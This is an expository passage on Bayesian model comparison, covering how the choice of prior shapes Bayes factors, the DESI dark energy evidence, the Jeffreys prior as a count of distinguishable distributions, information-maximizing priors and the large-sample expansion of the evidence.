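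Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, see only one clear consensus after almost seventy years of debate, that p-values and Bayesian evidence answer different questions. A p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if the null is true, and it assigns no probability to the alternative. Frequentists commonly resolve the conflict by demanding a stricter threshold as data accumulate, and Ong and colleagues regard the five-sigma rule for discoveries in particle physics as a rough version of this. In their view, the Bayesian evidence already includes that adjustment.

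Much of the dispute is about whether anyone believes an effect is exactly zero. If the null is instead that the effect is small, with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 0.02, then 10,000 measurements averaging 0.025 favour it over the τ = 1 model by 24 to 1. The mean is probably not exactly zero, as the significance test indicates, but it is much closer to zero than the τ = 1 prior implied, which is why the Bayes factor favours the null. These conclusions are compatible, but reporting only that the null was rejected, or favoured, does not make clear which is meant.

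### A falling ball and a falling sheet of paper

Fowlie uses Jeffreys's example of an object in free fall to show where a prior width can come from. One law makes the distance quadratic in time, and the other adds a cubic term ct³. There are only four measurements. The evidence is the product of the probabilities of each measurement given the earlier ones, so the Bayes factor is also a product, with one factor per measurement.

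Both laws make broad predictions for the first measurement, and the quadratic does better by a factor of about 1.2. The second measurement favours it by a further factor of 2.9. Those two points roughly fix the quadratic law's two parameters, so it predicts the third point sharply, while the cubic law still has three parameters and only two data points. The quadratic does about 18 times better on the third point. Both laws make fairly specific predictions for the fourth, and the factor is about 2. Together, the four measurements favour the quadratic law by about 120 to 1.

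This calculation gives c a Gaussian prior centred on zero with a width of 50 m/s³. At that width, the cubic term would typically shift the object by 50 metres in the first second, about ten times as far as gravity moves it. Fowlie asks what physical effect the term is meant to describe. If it is a possible drift in the strength of gravity, background knowledge limits c to far below 1 m/s³, and a prior that narrow gives a Bayes factor close to 1. If the object is a fluttering sheet of paper, a width well above 1 m/s³ is reasonable, and the Bayes factor again penalises the cubic term.

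With the narrow prior, the extra parameter incurs no penalty, which contradicts the usual advice to leave it out. Fowlie accepts this. The cubic term may be irrelevant to four measurements and still matter for later ones, and someone who strongly believed that gravity varies with time should express that belief in the prior odds.

### Choosing the width by rule

Statisticians have looked for rules that fix the width when nobody knows what size of effect to expect. One is to use the *unit-information prior*, which carries as much information about the parameter as a single observation. For measurements with variance 1 that means τ = 1, so this rule gives the original Bayes factor of 2.2. The rule removes Bartlett's problem because it gives everyone the same finite width.

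The rule depends on what counts as an observation. Suppose the laboratory had recorded the 100 measurements as ten averages of ten. The information about the mean is the same, but each observation now has variance 0.1, so the rule gives τ = 0.32 and the Bayes factor rises to 5.2. The rule also ties the prior to the precision of the instrument, which usually has no bearing on the size of the effect.

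A second family of methods lets some of the data set the prior. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, explain the idea for the Gaussian mean. A flat prior is improper, but after the first m observations the posterior is a proper distribution, which can then serve as the prior for the rest. All the models under comparison treat those first m observations identically, so they drop out of the ranking. The result is a *partial Bayes factor*. In the Gaussian test it equals

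√(m/N) × exp(z²/2 − m a²/2),

where a is the average of the m training observations and z is the number of standard errors for the whole sample. The arbitrary constant in the flat prior has cancelled. But the answer depends on which observations one trains on. If a single training observation happens to be 0.25, the Bayes factor is 2.2. If it happens to be 1.5, which is unremarkable for noise of this size, the Bayes factor is 0.74 and the verdict has changed sides.

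The *intrinsic* Bayes factor of James Berger and Luis Pericchi averages over all the possible training samples, so the result doesn't depend on which one is picked. For a typical set of 100 measurements with the given average, the arithmetic mean is 1.6 and the geometric mean is 1.3. Anthony O'Hagan's *fractional* Bayes factor instead raises the whole likelihood to a small power b and uses that as the training information, which gives √b × exp[(1−b) z²/2]. The analyst then has to choose b instead of τ, and the result depends on that choice. With b = 1/100, the equivalent of one observation, it is 2.2 again, and with b = 1/10 it is 5.3.

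| Method | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-information prior | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| Fractional, b = 1/N | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| Intrinsic, arithmetic mean | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Intrinsic, geometric mean | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| Most favourable zero-centred Gaussian prior | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The result is 2.5 standard errors from zero in both columns. The first four methods agree to within a factor of two, and all of them reproduce the paradox at N = 10,000. They make the prior less arbitrary, but they don't reconcile the Bayes factor with the p-value.

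Training also discards information. In Fowlie's example, a method that trained on the first three measurements would keep only the last factor of about 2 out of a total of 120. Most of the preference for the quadratic law came from the early measurements, where the prior on c matters most. Whether that loss is prudent or wasteful depends on how much one trusts the prior's 50 m/s³.

The last row of the table is *sensitivity analysis*, which means computing the Bayes factor over a range of priors and reporting how it varies. For this test, no Gaussian prior centred on zero can produce more than 5.5 to 1 in favour of an effect, and the evidence favours an effect only if τ is below 2.3 (with N = 100). Ong and colleagues use a more general bound, under which a p-value of p corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most 1/(−e p ln p). For p = 0.012, no prior covered by the bound gives more than about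 6.75, far below the odds of 80 to 1 against the null that the p-value might seem to imply.

### Gelman and Yao's objection

Andrew Gelman and Yuling Yao, in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, list the failure of Bayes factors under flat or weak priors among the gaps in the Bayesian approach. They object that the evidence depends heavily on features of the prior that analysts usually assign arbitrarily and that make almost no difference to the posterior. In the Gaussian test, changing τ from 1 to 10 moved the estimate of the mean by one per cent but changed the Bayes factor by a factor of nearly ten. A careless choice of prior that is harmless in estimation can therefore decide a model comparison, and analysts cannot detect the problem by looking at the posterior.

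The usual reply is that the prior is part of the model. Dobson, Van Eylen and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Improving exoplanet mass characterisation with Bayesian model selection*, where they criticise selection criteria that use only the best fit and the number of parameters. They fit elongated planetary orbits once with a uniform prior on the orbit's shape and once with an informative one, and treat the two as separate models with separate evidences. On this view, τ = 1 and τ = 10 are two hypotheses about how large effects tend to be, and the data favour the first by almost ten to one.

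The reply is sound if somebody holds the hypothesis. A theory that predicts effects of about 10 has made a worse prediction than one that predicts effects of about 1, and a fair comparison should reflect the difference. But if an analyst picks τ = 10 only to be vague, the Bayes factor is correct for a model that nobody proposed. The free-fall example avoids this problem because the physics of gravity or of paper gives the width a meaning. The width has much less meaning in a current controversy in cosmology.

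### Evidence for evolving dark energy

In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, the universe's expansion accelerates because of a cosmological constant, a form of dark energy whose density never changes. In its main rival, the ratio w of dark energy's pressure to its density varies as w₀ + w_a(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today. ΛCDM is the single point w₀ = −1, w_a = 0, so the comparison has the same form as the Gaussian test, a point inside a diffuse alternative, but with two extra parameters instead of one. The formula for w is a convenient description that isn't derived from a physical theory, so theory doesn't determine how far w₀ and w_a might range.

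The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies and uses a characteristic distance between them to measure the expansion of the universe. In 2025 the DESI collaboration combined its second data release with the cosmic microwave background and reported a preference for evolving dark energy of 3.1 standard errors. Adding the supernova catalogue DES-SN5YR raised the preference to 4.2 standard errors. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2025), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, then computed the evidence with DESI's own prior ranges, −3 to 1 for w₀ and −3 to 2 for w_a. For the galaxies and microwave background, the log Bayes factor is −0.57, slightly in favour of the standard model. Evolving dark energy improves the log-likelihood by about 6.25 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 500, but the Occam factor cancels all of this improvement.

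Layton, Hall and Robertson (2026), in *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior*, repeated the comparison with uniform priors over narrower ranges, −2 to 0 and −2 to 2. They also used the Jeffreys prior, which spreads its weight evenly over distinguishable distributions. Each row of the table adds a supernova catalogue to the DESI and microwave data, and positive numbers favour evolving dark energy.

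| Supernova catalogue | Wider uniform prior (Ong and colleagues) | Narrower uniform prior (Layton and colleagues) | Jeffreys prior (Layton and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.57 | −0.06 | −11.54 |
| Pantheon+ | −1.70 | −1.05 | −10.57 |
| Union3 | +1.37 | +2.34 | −10.68 |
| DES-SN5YR | +3.32 | +3.65 | −5.52 |
| DES-Dovekie | −0.30 | +0.33 | −9.18 |

The narrower ranges cover less than half the area of the wider ones, which by itself should add about 0.9 to each log Bayes factor. The actual increases run from 0.3 to 1.0, partly because Layton and colleagues left out data on how intervening matter distorts the microwave background. Hergt and colleagues halved the range of w₀ but kept that of w_a, which should add ln 2, or about 0.7, to the +3.32 in the table. They obtained about +4 with DES-SN5YR, as expected.

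Differences of this size reverse a verdict only when it was already nearly even. The choice of supernova data matters more. Replacing DES-SN5YR with its recalibrated version, DES-Dovekie, lowers the log Bayes factor by more than 3 under either uniform prior. Ong and colleagues trace the earlier preference for the model with two extra parameters to a conflict between DES-SN5YR and the DESI data, which those parameters could absorb and which the recalibration largely removed.

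Much wider priors could still reverse the stronger results. Patel, Chakraborty and Amendola (2024), in *The prior dependence of the DESI results*, made this point about DESI's first data release. Once a uniform prior covers the whole region where the likelihood is appreciable, widening both ranges by a factor α only lowers the prior density, so the log Bayes factor for evolving dark energy falls by 2 ln α. With Pantheon+, the first release gave a log Bayes factor of +0.65 for evolving dark energy, and moving the lower limits from −3 to −4.6 for w₀ and to −5 for w_a was enough to cancel it. With DES-SN5YR, cancelling the preference required limits of about −15 and −18.

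Those last numbers look absurd but have a precedent. Patel and colleagues note that the Dark Energy Survey, which produced the DES supernova catalogue, had used prior ranges of −10 to 5 and −20 to 10. These ranges cover about 22 times the area of DESI's and would subtract 3.1 from the log Bayes factor. In the first release, all three supernova catalogues had favoured evolving dark energy, with log Bayes factors of 0.65, 2.4 and 2.8, so the wider prior would have reversed all three verdicts. Patel and colleagues count this against the method and refer readers to a more radical proposal, to give up Bayesian model comparison in favour of frequentist tests. Ong and colleagues instead call the sensitivity to the prior a useful safeguard against premature claims of discovery.

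The Jeffreys prior makes the largest difference. With DES-SN5YR, it turns odds of 38 to 1 for evolving dark energy into 250 to 1 against, while the estimates of w₀ and w_a stay almost the same. Layton and colleagues find that this prior puts most of its weight near w₀ = w_a = 0, where dark energy would behave like ordinary matter and the universe would not accelerate. Such universes are very easy to tell apart, and the data rule them out decisively, so the Occam penalty grows by almost ten nats.

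Layton and colleagues also tested how much the limits of the ranges matter. Restricting w₀ to between −1 and 0 and w_a to between −1 and 1 shifted the log evidence by 1.36 under the uniform prior but by only 0.1 under the Jeffreys prior. This stability is an advantage, but a stable answer can still rest on a prior that few cosmologists would accept as describing their expectations. They do not claim that the Jeffreys prior is the right one, and they point out that it changes with the experiment. Their result shows that the choice of prior can outweigh 4.2 standard errors.

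Prior ranges matter less when the evidence is strong and the parameters have natural limits. *The H0 world cup II* (Schöneberg, Poulin and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen proposed explanations of the Hubble tension, the disagreement between the expansion rate measured nearby and the rate inferred from the early universe. Early dark energy, a component that was briefly important before the first atoms formed, had the highest log Bayes factor, 10.5.

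They warn that the figure depends on their priors, which for several of the models have no compelling theoretical basis. For early dark energy, though, we can bound how much wider priors would reduce it. Its share of the total energy had a uniform prior up to 0.3, and a share cannot exceed 1, so widening that range lowers the log Bayes factor by at most 1.2 nats. The starting value of the field is an angle, and its prior already covers nearly all possible values. The third parameter, the epoch when the component begins to fade, had a prior spanning one factor of ten in redshift. Extending it to six factors of ten would lower the log Bayes factor by another 1.8. It would still be above 7, or more than 1,000 to 1, provided that the local measurements of the expansion rate are correct.

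## Counting the distributions that data can tell apart

An analyst with no theory to supply a prior often spreads it evenly over the parameter's range, but the result depends on which parameter the analyst chooses. Suppose a radioactive substance has a half-life between 1 and 10 seconds. A uniform prior on the half-life gives values below 2 seconds a probability of 11%. A uniform prior on the decay rate, which is inversely proportional to the half-life, gives those same values 56%. If precise measurements then put the half-life near 1.5 seconds, the evidence is 4.4 times higher with the uniform prior on the rate than with the one on the half-life. If they put it near 8 seconds, the evidence is 6.4 times lower.

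A given prior can be expressed in new parameters by converting its density, but the rule "make the prior uniform" yields a different prior for each way of writing the model. In the 1990s the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian argued in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics on The Space of Probability Distributions* that the rule misstates people's intent, which is to treat all distributions, rather than all parameter values, as equally likely. Applying that idea requires a way to count distributions. Neighbouring parameter values give nearly identical distributions, so the count should include only those that N data points could tell apart.

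### When two distributions are too close

Suppose that N independent observations come from the distribution at θ or from the one at θ′, and a statistician has to say which. There are two possible mistakes, rejecting θ when it is true and accepting it when θ′ is true. Let the statistician hold the probability of the first mistake below some small ε, and write β for the lowest probability of the second mistake that any test can then achieve. *Stein's lemma* says that as N grows, β falls roughly as

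exp(−N D(θ‖θ′)),

where D(θ‖θ′) is the relative entropy between the two distributions. The reason is that when θ is true, each observation adds D(θ‖θ′) on average to the log-likelihood ratio in its favour. After N observations, typical data are about exp(N D) times as probable under θ as under θ′. A test that accepts θ whenever the data look typical of it will therefore accept it wrongly with a probability of about exp(−N D).

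If D is much smaller than 1/N, this exponential is still close to 1 and the test is nearly useless. Balasubramanian accordingly treats θ′ as indistinguishable from θ when

D(θ‖θ′) ≤ κ/N, with κ = ln((1−ε)/β*),

where β* is the error rate that counts as too high. Setting ε to 5% and β* to 58%, for example, makes κ equal to ½. The parameter values that satisfy the inequality form the *region of indistinguishability* around θ.

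The lemma is about two fixed distributions and a growing N, whereas here θ′ moves closer to θ as N grows. Balasubramanian acknowledges this, and proves only that the error inside the region does not fall exponentially. The error can be checked directly, because in large samples the test amounts to comparing two Gaussians. At κ = ½ the edge of the region is one standard error from θ. A test that wrongly rejects θ 5% of the time will wrongly accept it 74% of the time when the truth lies at that edge. The 58% is therefore cautious, and the region contains only distributions that are hard to distinguish.

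### Fisher information and the size of the region

For large N the region is small, so only the behaviour of relative entropy near θ matters. It is zero at θ′ = θ and positive everywhere else, so its slope there is zero and the leading term is quadratic. For a small step Δ,

D(θ‖θ+Δ) ≈ ½ Δᵀ J Δ.

The matrix J is the *Fisher information*. Its entry for parameters i and j is the average, under the distribution at θ, of the product of the derivatives of ln p(x | θ) with respect to θ_i and θ_j. A large J means that a small change in the parameters alters the distribution a lot. Frequentists use J to build hypothesis tests and confidence intervals, and Bayesians use it to define a default prior (Ly, Marsman and colleagues, 2017, *A Tutorial on Fisher Information*). The information from N independent observations is NJ, and the inverse of NJ is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can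 have.

With this approximation, the region of indistinguishability is the set of steps for which Δᵀ J Δ ≤ 2κ/N. This is an ellipsoid, long in the directions where J is small. Rescaling the axes by J turns it into a ball of radius √(2κ/N), and the standard formula for the volume of a ball in d dimensions then gives its volume in the original parameters:

(2πκ/N)^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2+1) √det J).

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions. In the formula, only √det J varies from point to point within the model.

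### Equal weight for every region

Now cover the whole model with such regions and give each the same prior weight. Imagine a model that consists of several pieces, with J constant on each. A piece with parameter volume U needs a number of regions proportional to U divided by the volume of one region, so its share of the prior is

U √det J / (the sum of the same product over all the pieces).

The factors that contain κ, N and Γ are the same for every piece, so they cancel. As the pieces become smaller, the prior density approaches

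p(θ) = √det J(θ) / V, where V = ∫ √det J(θ) dθ.

This is the *Jeffreys prior*, and V is the *model volume*. Neither depends on the choice of parameters. Replacing θ with a function of θ changes J by exactly the factor that compensates for the stretching of the axis. In the half-life example, analysts who work with the rate get the same prior and the same evidence as analysts who work with the half-life.

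Harold Jeffreys proposed this prior long before Balasubramanian's argument and recommended it for this invariance. But Balasubramanian points out in *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions* that many other measures of distance between distributions would yield a prior that is also invariant under a change of parameters, and Jeffreys considered several. The counting argument gives a reason to prefer the Jeffreys prior. There is also a mathematical reason. Nielsen (2020) reports in *An Elementary Introduction to Information Geometry* that the Fisher information is the only metric, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a stronger statistical kind of invariance. In essence, distances must stay the same when the data are replaced by a summary that loses no information about the parameters.

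Balls cannot fill space without overlapping, so any cover counts some distributions twice. The longer paper covers the model with as few balls as possible and proves that, as the regions shrink, the amount of overlap is the same everywhere, so it too cancels. The one assumption that no theorem justifies is that a region of indistinguishability deserves the same weight wherever it lies in the model, which is why the paper calls its argument a "construction" and not a "derivation". Someone with reason to think one part of the model more likely than another should weight the regions accordingly instead.

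### The coin

For a coin with probability of heads θ, the derivative of the log-probability is 1/θ for a head and −1/(1−θ) for a tail. Averaging the squares gives

J = θ × 1/θ² + (1−θ) × 1/(1−θ)² = 1/(θ(1−θ)).

J is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin with θ = 0.01, so a change of a given size in θ is much easier to detect near the ends of its range. The angle φ = 2 arcsin √θ, which runs from 0 to π as θ runs from 0 to 1, removes this unevenness. Its derivative with respect to θ is 1/√(θ(1−θ)) = √J, so the Fisher information of φ is 1 everywhere. Equal steps in φ are therefore equally easy to detect, and the model volume is the length of φ's range, V = π. The Jeffreys prior is uniform in φ. Its density in θ is 1/(π√(θ(1−θ))), the form that *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* (2023) gives.

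At κ = ½ a region extends one standard error to each side of its centre. With 100 tosses the standard error of φ is 1/√100 = 0.1, so each region is 0.2 wide and the coin model contains π/0.2, or about 16, distinguishable coins. Neighbouring centres are two standard errors apart, so someone choosing between two neighbours would be wrong about 16% of the time. The table divides the range of φ into 16 equal parts and converts them back to θ. It shows only the lower eight because the other eight mirror them.

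| Part | Range of θ | Width in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.010 to 0.038 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.038 to 0.084 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.084 to 0.146 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.146 to 0.222 | 0.076 |
| 6 | 0.222 to 0.309 | 0.086 |
| 7 | 0.309 to 0.402 | 0.094 |
| 8 | 0.402 to 0.500 | 0.098 |

The coins are packed about ten times as densely at the ends as in the middle. The Jeffreys prior assigns 20% probability to values of θ below 0.1 but 13% to values between 0.4 and 0.6, an interval twice as long.

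Replacing the uniform prior on θ with the Jeffreys prior has a modest effect on the comparison with a fair coin. For 12 heads in 20 tosses, the uniform prior favours the fair coin by 2.5 to 1 and the Jeffreys prior by 3.8 to 1. For 16 heads, the evidence for an unknown bias is about 10 to 1 with the uniform prior and 8 to 1 with the Jeffreys prior. Both changes shift the comparison towards the fair coin because the Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values of θ near 0 and 1, which fit neither result well.

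The figure of 16 depends on κ, which is set by convention. Levitin, Toffoli and Walton, in *Information and Distinguishability of Ensembles of Identical Quantum States*, avoid the convention by using Shannon's theory of communication. They study measurements on a quantum system with two possible outcomes, which is mathematically the same as tossing a coin. They treat the choice of θ as a message and the count of heads as the signal received, and calculate how many different messages per use the channel can carry with a negligible error rate when the sender codes over a long sequence of uses. For N tosses the answer is √(πN/2e), or 7.6 coins when N is 100. This is about half of Balasubramanian's count at κ = ½, because the requirement is stricter. Both counts grow as √N, and under both methods the best choice of messages in large samples is uniform in the angle.

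The count grows faster with sample size when a model has more parameters. A three-sided die has two free parameters, and its V is 2π. With 100 throws at κ = ½, each region has an area of π/100 in units where J is 1 in every direction, so the model contains about 200 of them. With 1,000 throws it contains about 2,000, whereas the coin's count rises only from 16 to 50. In general, the count is proportional to V N^(d/2). For large samples, the Occam factor is roughly the number of these distributions that fit the data well divided by the total.

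All of this rests on the quadratic approximation, which is poor for small N and near θ = 0 and θ = 1. A coin with θ = 0.002 will usually produce no heads in 100 tosses, so the distribution of the number of heads is far from Gaussian. For small samples, one can count exactly by summing over all possible data sets.

### Models with infinite volume

Many common models have infinite volume. For a Gaussian with known standard deviation σ, the Fisher information of the mean is 1/σ², so V is the length of the permitted range divided by σ. With no limit on the mean, V is infinite and the Jeffreys prior is the same improper flat prior that caused trouble in the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Balasubramanian assumes a bounded parameter space and remarks that one can put a cut-off on an unbounded one, but the number of distinguishable distributions then depends on the cut-off. With σ = 1 and 100 measurements,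 there are 50 distinguishable means in a range of length 10 and 500 in a range of length 100. We still have to choose the range, as we had to choose the prior width τ, and counting distributions doesn't tell us how.

The cut-off also matters when both models have the same number of parameters. Psychologists have two competing laws for how the perceived strength of a stimulus depends on its physical strength. Fechner's law is logarithmic and Stevens's is a power law, and each has two adjustable parameters. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, Stevens's model contains more distinguishable distributions and fits random noise better. The experiments behind this conclusion restricted the exponent in Stevens's law to values between 0 and 3. Raising the upper cut-off could only increase the volume of Stevens's model, so the ranking would stay the same,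 but a low enough cut-off could reverse it.

Whether V is finite can also depend on the experiment. Suppose we toss the coin until the first head and record the number of tosses. The Fisher information for each run is 1/(θ²(1−θ)), because a run lasts 1/θ tosses on average. Near θ = 0 its square root behaves like 1/θ, so every tenfold reduction in θ adds another 2.3 to V, and V is infinite. Coins with θ of one in a thousand and one in ten thousand are now easy to distinguish, because we keep tossing until a head appears. The Jeffreys prior changes with the stopping rule because it describes what an experiment can resolve, not anyone's opinion about the coin.

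### Directions too thin to measure

The covering argument gives the Jeffreys prior in the limit as N goes to infinity, where the regions shrink to nothing and every direction in the model is wide by comparison. Real experiments are far from this limit, and many scientific models have directions narrower than a single region.

Suppose a model has two parameters and its distributions form a strip 50 standard errors long and 0.02 wide. A region at κ = ½ is two standard errors across, so an experimenter can distinguish about 25 positions along the strip but none across its width. The volume formula divides the strip's area by the area of a region, π, and gives 0.3, which makes no sense as a count of distributions. The formula becomes accurate only when the strip is several standard errors wide, which would take tens of thousands of times as much data.

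If the width were constant along the strip, the error would cancel and the prior, at least, would be right. A varying width distorts the prior. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a cone-shaped model. One parameter, ϑ, runs from 0 to 1 and spans 50 standard errors. At each value of ϑ, n further parameters trace out a small sphere whose diameter is ϑ standard errors. The experiment measures ϑ well but reveals almost nothing about the other parameters. Yet the Jeffreys prior on ϑ has density (n+1)ϑⁿ. With n = 10, it gives the lower half of the range a probability of one in 2,048, although the data could resolve about a dozen values there.

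Mattingly and colleagues note that scientific models typically have this shape, with a few long directions, many short ones, and lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude. Abbott and Machta (2023), in *Far from Asymptopia*, say that the shortest direction is often 10⁻¹⁰ times as important as the longest. Repeating an experiment M times stretches every direction by only √M, so lengthening the shortest by a factor of 10¹⁰ would take 10²⁰ repetitions.

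### Priors that maximize information

Mattingly and colleagues propose to keep N finite and choose the prior from which the experimenter can expect to learn most. The *mutual information* between the parameters and the data is

I = ∫ p(θ) D(p(x | θ) ‖ p(x)) dθ,

where p(x) is the prior's average prediction for the data x. It equals the expected information that the data will give about θ. Like the Jeffreys prior, the prior that maximizes it does not depend on how the model is parameterized. In the limit of infinite data the two priors coincide, a result that statisticians had already used to justify the Jeffreys prior.

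With finite data, the maximizing prior is nearly always discrete, putting all its weight on a limited number of points. For a single coin toss, it gives probability ½ to a coin that always lands heads and ½ to one that always lands tails, so the toss yields one bit of information about the coin. Under the Jeffreys prior, the same toss would yield only 0.44 bits, because that prior includes many coins whose outcomes are hard to predict. As the number of tosses rises, the maximizing prior gains more points and its weight moves inward from the ends.

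The discreteness of the best prior follows from the condition for maximizing the mutual information I. At every θ with nonzero weight, the relative entropy D(p(x | θ) ‖ p(x)) must equal I, and elsewhere it cannot exceed I. If it were lower at one weighted point than at another, moving weight from the first to the second would increase I. With finite data, this relative entropy is a very smooth function of θ, so it can reach its maximum only at isolated points unless it is constant. The exception is a model with an exact continuous symmetry, such as one whose parameter is a position on a circle, for which the best prior is uniform.

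For the mean of a Gaussian confined to a range of 10 standard errors, the best prior has five points, the same as the number of regions at κ = ½. In longer ranges, the number of points grows as the length to the power 4/3. A range 1,000 times longer has 10,000 times as many points, so the gaps between them shrink from a few standard errors to a few tenths of one, and the prior approaches a smooth distribution. Mattingly and colleagues argue that, along a direction the experiment can measure, this discreteness is no worse than rounding θ to as many digits as one can hope to measure.

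The advantage over the Jeffreys prior appears with more than one parameter. Mattingly and colleagues consider a radioactive source that contains equal amounts of two isotopes with unknown decay rates. An experimenter measures the remaining activity at two times, with some noise. The possible pairs of noise-free readings fill a thin, curved area in the plane, which tapers towards both ends. The Jeffreys prior spreads its weight evenly over this area, so it gives very little to the ends, even though a noisy experiment can measure only the position along the area's length.

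The information-maximizing prior adapts to the noise. When the noise is large, it allows only two possibilities, that neither isotope decays or that both decay immediately. With less noise, points appear along the edge where the two decay rates are equal, which is a model with one parameter. Points then appear on the other edges, and they fill the interior, where both rates vary freely, only when the data are accurate. Measuring two parameters instead of one takes about fifty times as much data, roughly the difference between a week of measurements and a year.

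Mattingly and colleagues calculated how much information the experiment would yield under several priors, with noise of 0.1 on each reading. The last column is the exponential of that information, which is the number of perfectly distinguishable outcomes that would carry the same amount.

| Prior | Information (nats) | Equivalent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Information-maximizing | 1.630 | 5.1 |
| Equal decay rates only | 1.418 | 4.1 |
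| Both rates free, Jeffreys prior | 1.296 | 3.7 |
| Three corners of the area | 1.098 | 3.0 |
| One isotope never decays | 0.852 | 2.3 |
| One isotope decays at once | 0.845 | 2.3 |

A one-parameter model is more informative than the full model with the Jeffreys prior because its prior is spread along the direction that the experiment can measure. Overfitting does not explain the difference, since an unmeasurable parameter can hardly help to fit noise.

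Unlike the evidence, this criterion depends on the planned experiment and not on the observed data, so it chooses a model in advance. The evidence favours models that concentrate probability on the observed data, so a candidate consisting of a single point at the best fit would win. Mattingly and colleagues show a Gaussian example in which, whatever the data, the evidence would never select their discrete prior over both the full model and one that allows only the two ends of the range.

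Abbott and Machta extended the decay model to as many as 26 isotopes, with readings at 26 time points and the same noise throughout. They define the *bias pressure* at θ as D(p(x | θ) ‖ p(x)) − I. It is large where the data that θ would produce are very improbable under the prior, and it is never positive for the information-maximizing prior.

The Jeffreys prior works badly with 26 parameters. A million parameter values drawn from it all predict readings within one small area. For typical readings, the prior pulls the estimate some 20 standard deviations away from the best fit. The experiment is expected to yield less than one bit of information under this prior. The worst bias pressure exceeds 500 bits, meaning that for some parameter values, the prior's predictions make typical data more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times less probable than the true distribution does. Under the information-maximizing prior,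 the expected information is almost the same for any model with more than three parameters.

These numbers also show why a parameter with no effect on the data leaves the evidence unchanged only if it is independent of the other parameters under the prior. Under the Jeffreys prior it generally isn't, because the volume in the thin directions varies along the long ones. Adding an unmeasurable parameter can therefore shift the prior on the measurable ones, and the evidence falls if the prior moves away from values that fit the data.

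The problem is milder in smaller models. Abbott and Machta calculated a worst bias pressure of about 14 bits for a standard model of an enzyme reaction with three rate constants, and did not consider the resulting bias extreme. For a reaction with eight rate constants, it was 28 bits. In that model, the best prior put weight on at least five different simplified versions of the reaction, because no single one describes it well. So the appropriate simple model can be a mixture of several approximations.

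The proposal has drawbacks that its advocates acknowledge. The best prior depends on how much data the experimenter plans to collect. Someone who tosses a coin ten times and then decides on ninety more cannot use the first posterior as the prior for the second stage, as Bayes' theorem would normally allow, because the best prior for a hundred tosses puts its weight on different points. A discrete prior also almost certainly excludes the true parameter value. Mattingly and colleagues reply that an effective theory is supposed to ignore details below the experiment's resolution. That defence is reasonable if the prior is meant to report what an experiment can establish, but it won't satisfy someone who wants the prior to express a belief about nature.

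The best prior is also hard to compute when there are many parameters. Abbott and Machta suggest that an ordinary smooth prior with a few adjustable settings may be more practical. In their tests, a log-normal prior on the decay rates, chosen with no special justification, did better than the Jeffreys prior in high dimensions, although it too got worse as parameters were added. They recommend choosing the settings to minimize the worst bias pressure.

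## The evidence in large samples: parameter count, volume and robustness

When data are plentiful, thin directions no longer distort the Jeffreys prior, and we can calculate the evidence analytically with an error that shrinks as 1/N. Besides the fit, the result contains three terms that penalize or reward a model, and only one of them depends on the number of parameters.

### Expanding around the best fit

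With the Jeffreys prior the evidence is

p(D) = (1/V) ∫ √det J(θ) L(θ) dθ,

where L(θ) is short for the likelihood p(D | θ). For N independent observations, ln L is a sum of N terms, so it makes sense to measure its curvature per observation. Let Ĩ be the matrix of second derivatives of −(1/N) ln L at the best fit θ̂. Ĩ is the curvature in the data that actually arrived, while J is the average curvature one would expect if the distribution at θ̂ were true. Near the best fit,

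L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) exp[−(N/2) (θ−θ̂)ᵀ Ĩ (θ−θ̂)].

This Gaussian has a width of order 1/√N. Over so short a distance √det J hardly changes, so its value at θ̂ comes out of the integral, and the Gaussian that remains integrates to (2π/N)^(d/2) / √det Ĩ. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives

−ln p(D) = −ln L(θ̂) + (d/2) ln(N/2π) + ln V + ½ ln(det Ĩ / det J) + O(1/N).

Balasubramanian obtained this formula, together with the 1/N corrections, by treating the evidence as a problem in statistical mechanics. N acts as an inverse temperature and −ln L / N as an energy, so collecting data resembles cooling a system until it settles near its lowest-energy state. The derivation requires a finite V, a single best fit in the interior of the parameter space and a curvature matrix that is positive definite at that point. The true distribution does not have to belong to the model.

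For the coin that came up heads 12 times in 20 tosses, the fit contributes 13.46 nats, the dimension term ½ ln(20/2π) 0.58 and the volume term ln π 1.14. For a coin, Ĩ equals J at the best fit, so the last term is zero. The total is 15.18 nats, against an exact value of 15.20, so the large-sample formula is already accurate for this model at 20 tosses. The total for a fair coin is 13.86 nats, so the formula gives an evidence ratio of 3.75 to 1 in favour of the fair coin, compared with 3.80 to 1 from the exact calculation.

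### What the terms measure

The first term grows in proportion to N, so with enough data it determines every comparison between models that differ in how closely they can approximate the true distribution. The second term is a penalty that grows only as the logarithm of N. A hundredfold increase in data raises it by 2.3 nats per parameter, because the posterior narrows tenfold in each direction while the prior stays the same. The third term is a penalty for the number of distinguishable distributions in the model, and it does not depend on N.

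A curved model shows how the last term, which Balasubramanian calls robustness, works. Suppose each observation is a point in the plane, scattered around an unknown centre with variance 1 in both directions, and the model says that the centre lies somewhere on an arc of a circle of radius R. If the parameter is the distance along the arc, J is 1 everywhere. Suppose also that the average of the observations lies a distance r from the arc. If it is on the inner side, the arc bends towards it and Ĩ = 1 − r/R. If it is on the outer side, the arc bends away from it and Ĩ = 1 + r/R.

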